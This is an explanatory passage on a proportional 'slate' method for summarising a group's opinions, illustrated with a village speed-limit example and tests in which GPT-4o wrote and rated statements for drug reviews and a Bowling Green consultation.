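The length of each statement should be proportional to the number of people it represents. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. If a slate gave each opinion one sentence of the same length, readers would get the impression that the group was evenly divided. Under their rule, the majority's opinion gets nine-tenths of the space.

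If our village has 100 words, each resident is entitled to 10 of them. One possible slate is:

| Statement | Residents it represents | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit should be 20 | three certain of 20 | 30 |
| The limit should be 20 or 30 | two undecided between them, two certain of 30 | 40 |
| The limit should be 30 or 40 | one undecided between them, one certain of 40 | 20 |
| The limit should be 10 | one certain of 10 | 10 |

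Each of the ten residents accepts the statement that represents her, and that statement excludes 2.4 limits on average. The strongest single statement that all ten accept excludes none.

The method also lets groups object. A slate is unfair if some group is large enough to be entitled to the words for a statement that all its members rate at or above a certain level, while they all rate their assigned statements below that level. The two residents who are certain of 30 might insist on "The limit should be 30", and they are entitled to 20 words for it. If every resident insisted on the most exact statement they accept, the slate would grow to six statements and exclude an average of 2.7 limits per resident. "Keep children safe" excludes the same average on the residents' own readings, but anyone who reads the six-statement slate can see that the residents disagree.

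Ratings let people reward a statement for saying more. In one of Boehmer and colleagues' simulations, people hold views on five issues, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For each issue a statement mentions, a person gives it 2.5 points, minus one point for each step between its position and hers. Mentioning another issue therefore raises her rating if the statement is within two steps of her view on that issue and lowers it if the gap is wider.

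For real opinions, the language model GPT-4o wrote the statements and predicted how much people would like them. The tests used three sets of drug reviews and comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of about 160 words per slate. The statements that the new method assigned to people had average ratings between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, while those from four simpler methods averaged between 2.5 and 3.3. For the reviews of an obesity drug, the new method's lead over two of the others could have been due to chance.

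Those ratings came from the same language model, given different instructions, because Boehmer and colleagues could not ask the people who had written the reviews and comments. They do mention an earlier pilot with hundreds of participants, which produced five statements about how chatbots should adapt to their users. Even if the ratings are accurate, an average of 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6 suggests that many people would be only moderately satisfied with the statement meant for them.

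A slate describes a group's opinions without choosing between them. This makes it suitable for a report to the council or a summary of a consultation, where a single statement would have to leave out a minority or say very little. But the council can't set four speed limits on the same stretch of road, so it would still have to vote after reading the slate.
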